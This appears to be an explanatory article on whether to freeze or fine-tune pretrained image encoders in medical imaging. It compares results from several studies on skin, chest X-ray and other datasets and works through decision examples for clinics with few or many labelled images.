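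Medical studies don't settle whether to freeze or retrain the encoder. When Phuntsho and colleagues compared several ways of adapting a medical encoder in 2025, the linear probe had the lowest validation AUROC, 59.5%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of frozen, partly updated and fully updated encoders. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and only 1.4% reported on calibration or uncertainty. Most of these studies therefore cannot show whether freezing protects against deployment shift.

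### When the features are not good enough

The case for freezing depends on the pretrained features already suiting both the training images and the shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this by switching to an older encoder, MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. With this encoder, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on the animal photographs, both on familiar images (96% against 92%) and on shifted ones (71% against 66%). With the better encoder, the probe had been 4 points more accurate on the shifted images.

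The assumption that pretrained features are worth preserving often fails when natural-image encoders are used in medicine. DINOv3's features did badly on pathology slides and were close to useless on the hardest fetal brain planes. In such cases, freezing the encoder preserves little that is useful.

However, fine-tuning can only add features that appear in the training images. Suppose the encoder in the rash example did not respond to scaling, so that b₂ = 0. If every training image shows a smooth rash (t = 0), fine-tuning leaves b₂ at 0, and the network detects scaling no better than the frozen one. If the training images include both smooth and scaly rashes, fine-tuning can learn the right value of b₂. A hospital whose encoder has poor features and whose training set is narrow therefore needs to collect more varied images before it changes its training method.

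Keeping the encoder frozen is most likely to work when it was pretrained on images from many hospitals in the same field. In a Stanford dermatology study, for example, retraining only the last layer of a network already trained on skin cases worked at least as well as retraining the whole network.

A good match can also make fine-tuning work better. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares two encoders for prostate MRI on five tasks. Fine-tuning brought larger gains and took less time when it changed the features less. This change can only be measured after fine-tuning, so a hospital cannot use it to decide in advance. The sample is also small, with only two encoders.

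### Natural-image encoders on medical images

Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2024) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders on four medical image collections in *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?* The collections were APTOS, with 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease; DDSM, with 10,239 mammogram images; ISIC 2019; and CheXpert. They scored APTOS with weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct grade and penalises large errors more. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They used recall for ISIC and AUROC for DDSM and CheXpert.

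| Encoder and head | APTOS | DDSM | ISIC 2019 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, frozen, linear head | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.513 | 0.719 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned, linear head | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2, frozen, linear head | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.569 | 0.722 |
| DINOv2, frozen, transformer head | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned, linear head | 0.909 | 0.966 | 0.859 | 0.812 |

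Fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder with a linear head every time, and by far the most on skin lesions. Palés Huix and colleagues conclude that the encoder's high-level features do not suit medical tasks. But replacing the linear head with a transformer head closed between 66% and 84% of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 without changing the encoder, so much of that gap came from the linear head. However, the transformer head is about as large as the encoder, so it saves little training and can learn many new features of its own.

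They also froze the encoders block by block. Freezing the first eight blocks reduced performance only slightly, but freezing the later ones as well caused a sharp drop for most encoders, especially on skin lesions. Fine-tuning only the last few blocks may therefore give most of the benefit of fine-tuning them all. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the study does not test the kind of shift that worried Kumar and colleagues.

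A much larger frozen encoder does not remove the gap. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* compares a frozen DINOv3 that has 7 billion weights with fine-tuned networks that have 86 to 89 million. The table gives average AUROC in percent at 512 × 512 pixels for six of the seven collections.

| Collection | Frozen DINOv3-7B | Best fine-tuned network |
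|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 69.4 | 74.1 |
| VinDr-CXR | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| CheXpert | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.9 | 82.7 |
| UKA-CXR | 85.4 | 88.5 |

The fine-tuned networks lead by 3 to 5 points. The comparison slightly favours them because the right-hand column shows the best of five networks. The frozen encoder also had only a small head on its final output. On ChestX-ray14, Huang and colleagues gained 6 points by adding heads to every layer of a much smaller frozen DINOv3, so a better readout might close most of the gap.

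The same study tested its fine-tuned networks on X-rays from other hospitals, and those trained on MIMIC-CXR lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUROC on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The study didn't test the frozen encoder this way. But the frozen encoder was already 3.8 points behind on MIMIC-CXR, so it would probably have scored lower on the other datasets even if it had lost nothing. With more than 150,000 training images from varied patients, fine-tuning seems to do little harm under a moderate shift.

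### Encoders pretrained on chest X-rays

Fine-tuning adds much less when the encoder already suits the task. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested six medical and two general-purpose encoders on chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart in a balanced set of 5,000 images. SigLIP2 is a general-purpose image-text encoder.

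| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight (medical) | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| BiomedCLIP (medical) | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP2 (general) | 0.866 | 0.919 |
| DINOv2 (general) | 0.842 | 0.872 |

The frozen MedImageInsight beat both general-purpose encoders even after they were fine-tuned, and fine-tuning MedImageInsight made it slightly worse. Results for collapsed lungs were similar. Ark+, an encoder trained on the labels of many X-ray collections, scored 0.964 frozen and 0.965 fine-tuned, while fine-tuning raised SigLIP2 from 0.871 to 0.895. A hospital using a general-purpose encoder could have gained more by replacing it than by fine-tuning it.

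Li and colleagues may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do, because they set the encoder's learning rate a thousand times lower than the head's. At that rate, the encoder may hardly have changed.

When the task was to outline a collapsed lung, frozen encoders had Dice scores from 0.219 to 0.433 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning significantly improved seven of the eight encoders. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 0.476, about the same as SegFormer, a segmentation network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch (0.478). Features that work well for identifying a disease may therefore lack the detail needed to outline it.

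Fine-tuning also only partly removed a reliance on chest drains. Drains were present in 77% of patients with a small collapsed lung and 11% of patients without a collapse. The probe on the frozen MedImageInsight detected 96.7% of small collapses when a drain was present, but did no better than guessing when there was none. Fine-tuning raised detection without a drain to 72.0%. Recognising drains still helps a network match the training labels, so retraining on the same images cannot be expected to solve the problem.

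### Continued pretraining on unlabelled images

A hospital can also adapt the encoder without labels, by continuing self-supervised pretraining on its own images and then freezing the encoder again. Haggerty and Chandra (2024), in *Self-supervised learning for skin cancer diagnosis with limited training data*, tried this with a ResNet-50 and a method called Barlow Twins. The network processes two altered copies of each image and outputs a list of numbers for each. If C_ij is the correlation, over a batch of images, between number i for the first copy and number j for the second, training minimises

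Σᵢ (C_ii − 1)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first term makes each number match across the two copies. The second keeps different numbers from repeating the same information, which prevents the network from giving every image the same output.

Haggerty and Chandra trained on 2,554 images from ISIC 2019 and tested on 19,423 others. They used the same training images, without labels, for the extra pretraining and updated only the last three layers during it.

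| First pretraining on ImageNet | Extra pretraining | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | None | 59.3% | 65.7% |
| With labels | 2,554 skin images | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Self-supervised | None | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Self-supervised | 2,554 skin images | 69.4% | 69.6% |

Extra pretraining raised the accuracy of the probe on the label-trained encoder by 8 points, making it more accurate than fine-tuning without extra pretraining. With the self-supervised encoder, freezing and fine-tuning gave almost the same accuracy after extra pretraining. Adding 19,559 photographs of general skin disease and about 3,600 more skin lesion images to the 2,554 images brought no clear improvement, perhaps because most of the added pictures were less relevant.

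Plain accuracy is a weak measure here because nevi make up 55% of the test images, but weighted F1 rose by similar amounts. Class imbalance is a bigger problem in the second test, on tissue images of oral cancer with 122 labelled examples. Extra pretraining raised fine-tuned accuracy from 66.6% to 73.6%, but classifying every test image as cancer would have scored 76%.

The benefit of pretraining on the target images may also disappear if the hospital fine-tunes anyway. In a supplement to *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, the researchers pretrained a ResNet-152 on each target collection without labels. When frozen, it beat the ImageNet version on three of the four collections, and recall on ISIC rose from 0.461 to 0.610. After fine-tuning, the two versions differed by at most 0.006. The researchers also describe the target-pretrained network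 as the best frozen encoder overall, but DINOv2 beat it on APTOS and CheXpert.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α / r) PQ

where P has only r columns, Q has only r rows, and α is a fixed scale. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 8, the correction has 12,288 trainable weights instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

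This restriction can reduce accuracy. In the chest X-ray study above, LoRA scored 1.3 to 5.1 AUROC points below full fine-tuning on three large collections. The frozen 7-billion-weight encoder did better on all three than the DINOv3 vision transformer tuned with LoRA, but the convolutional DINOv3 network tuned with LoRA still beat the frozen encoder.

Training fewer weights does not guarantee safety under distribution shift either. Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, adapted MedSAM, a network with an encoder that extracts image features and a decoder that uses them to outline whatever lies inside a box drawn by the user. They trained it on skin lesions from ISIC 2018 and tested it on similar lesions from another source (PH2) and on breast ultrasound and mammograms. The table shows the average change in Dice score (0 to 1) from the original MedSAM.

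| What they trained | ISIC 2018 | PH2 | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| LoRA in encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| All encoder and decoder weights | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |

Full fine-tuning reduced performance on breast images the least, although it trained about 20 times as many weights as LoRA. Its learning rate was ten times lower, so its weights may have moved less. The drop in performance on breast images was closely related to changes in the decoder and hardly at all to changes in the encoder. Performance on mammograms matters little to a skin clinic, for which PH2 is a more realistic shift. On PH2, all the methods stayed within 0.03 of the original.

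*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives some support for freezing under shift. On every shifted dataset, a new method built on the frozen features of anatomix, a biomedical network, did better than fine-tuning either the whole network or only its decoder. The method also differs from ordinary training in other ways, so freezing may not explain its better results.

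### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five ways to improve on a linear probe that performs poorly. The label counts are rough judgements based on the studies above and earlier ones, because no study has compared all five on the same images.

| Remedy | Labelled images | Computing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another readout, such as heads on several layers | Hundreds to thousands | Low to moderate | Fitting chance patterns |
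| Domain-specific encoder | Ten per class can be enough | One pass per image | Pretraining too narrow for the task |
| Continued pretraining | No more than for a probe, but thousands of unlabelled images | Moderate | Learning to ignore useful cues, such as colour |
| Low-rank updates | Hundreds to thousands | Nearly as many passes as fine-tuning, but less memory | Lower accuracy than full fine-tuning |
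| Full fine-tuning | Thousands | High | Distorted features and overfitting |

Training the encoder on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as extracting features from that image, because training adds a backward pass. Training for 20 passes over the dataset therefore takes about 60 times as much computation as extracting the features once. Freezing the encoder saves this much only if the hospital stores the features and reuses them. If the encoder runs again at every training step, much of the saving disappears, because Palés Huix and colleagues found that linear heads on frozen encoders took more steps to reach their best score than fine-tuned networks did.

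Wrong labels are another risk. When the chest X-ray researchers randomly changed 10% of the training labels in VinDr-CXR, the AUROC of a fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 90.3 to 84.7. That loss is larger than the advantage of fine-tuning over the frozen encoder on that dataset. Wrong labels would also make a linear probe less accurate, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

Trying another encoder first makes sense because it takes the least work and is easy to undo. The next option is a larger readout, if there are enough labels. If the hospital still needs to fine-tune, it should train the probe beforehand, since this takes very little extra compute.

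### A clinic with ten labels per class

A clinic that wants to sort phone photographs of rashes into seven broad categories, and has ten labelled photographs of each, should keep the encoder frozen. A linear probe on 768 features has to fit 5,383 weights from 70 images, which is already a lot, and fine-tuning a ViT-B would adjust about 86 million. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, linear probes could do better than fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

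The clinic's best option is a broad dermatology encoder. With this many labels, DermLIP beat DINOv3 on the SCIN photographs, although its balanced accuracy was only 0.41. The clinic should penalize large weights strongly and avoid heads with millions of weights.

It can't choose between similar encoders using its own images. Suppose it trains on most of the 70 photographs, tests on the rest, and repeats this until it has tested each one. If the true accuracy is 40% in every category, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about

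√(0.4 × 0.6 / 70) = 0.059

so the measured score could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.52. The clinic would do better to rely on published comparisons and spend its time on labels. Another 20 photographs per category, or 140 in all, would bring it to the point where fine-tuning becomes worth testing. Until then, a dermatologist should read every case, because an accuracy near 0.4 is too low for diagnosis.

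### A clinic with ten thousand images

Suppose another clinic has 10,000 labelled dermoscopic images of skin lesions, with diagnoses in the same proportions as in HAM10000. It sets aside 1,500 for choosing settings and 1,500 for the final test, with no patient in more than one group. It also labels several hundred images from a second clinic that uses a different camera.

This clinic has enough data to test fine-tuning properly. It should compare a linear probe, a larger head on several layers of a frozen encoder, and a medium-sized encoder fine-tuned after probing. The linear probe will probably come last, but it is unclear which of the other two will do better. On skin lesions, a larger head on the frozen DINOv2 closed most of the gap to fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues' heads on a frozen DINOv3 matched networks trained specifically for skin.

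The amount of computation should not decide whether to retrain the encoder. Extracting features from all 10,000 images takes 10,000 forward passes, while fine-tuning on 7,000 of them for 20 epochs takes about as much computation as 420,000 forward passes. One modern GPU can still handle that for a medium-sized encoder.

Suppose fine-tuning gains a points on the clinic's own images and loses b points on those from the second clinic. If a share q of future patients come from the second clinic, fine-tuning gives higher average accuracy when

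a(1 − q) > bq, or q < a / (a + b)

For example, suppose the fine-tuned network scores 86% at the first clinic and 75% at the second, while the frozen encoder scores 83% and 77%. Fine-tuning then gains 3 points at the first clinic (a = 3) and loses 2 at the second (b = 2), so it is better as long as fewer than 60% of patients come from the second clinic. With the averages for ordinary fine-tuning and linear probes in Kumar and colleagues' tests, the limit would be only 24%. LP-FT did better than the probe on images from both the training distribution and the shifted one, so choosing it over the probe involved no trade-off.

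Small differences in balanced accuracy between the frozen and fine-tuned encoders should count as ties. Only about 17 of the 1,500 test images would show a dermatofibroma, so one more correct answer in that class raises balanced accuracy by 0.8 points. In a tie, the frozen encoder is the better choice because the clinic can retrain the classification head quickly when it buys a new camera or adds a diagnosis. If the clinic fine-tunes the encoder, it also has to recompute the temperature, the cut-offs for prediction sets and any estimates of its doctors' accuracy that depend on similar past cases, since all of these came from the old network.
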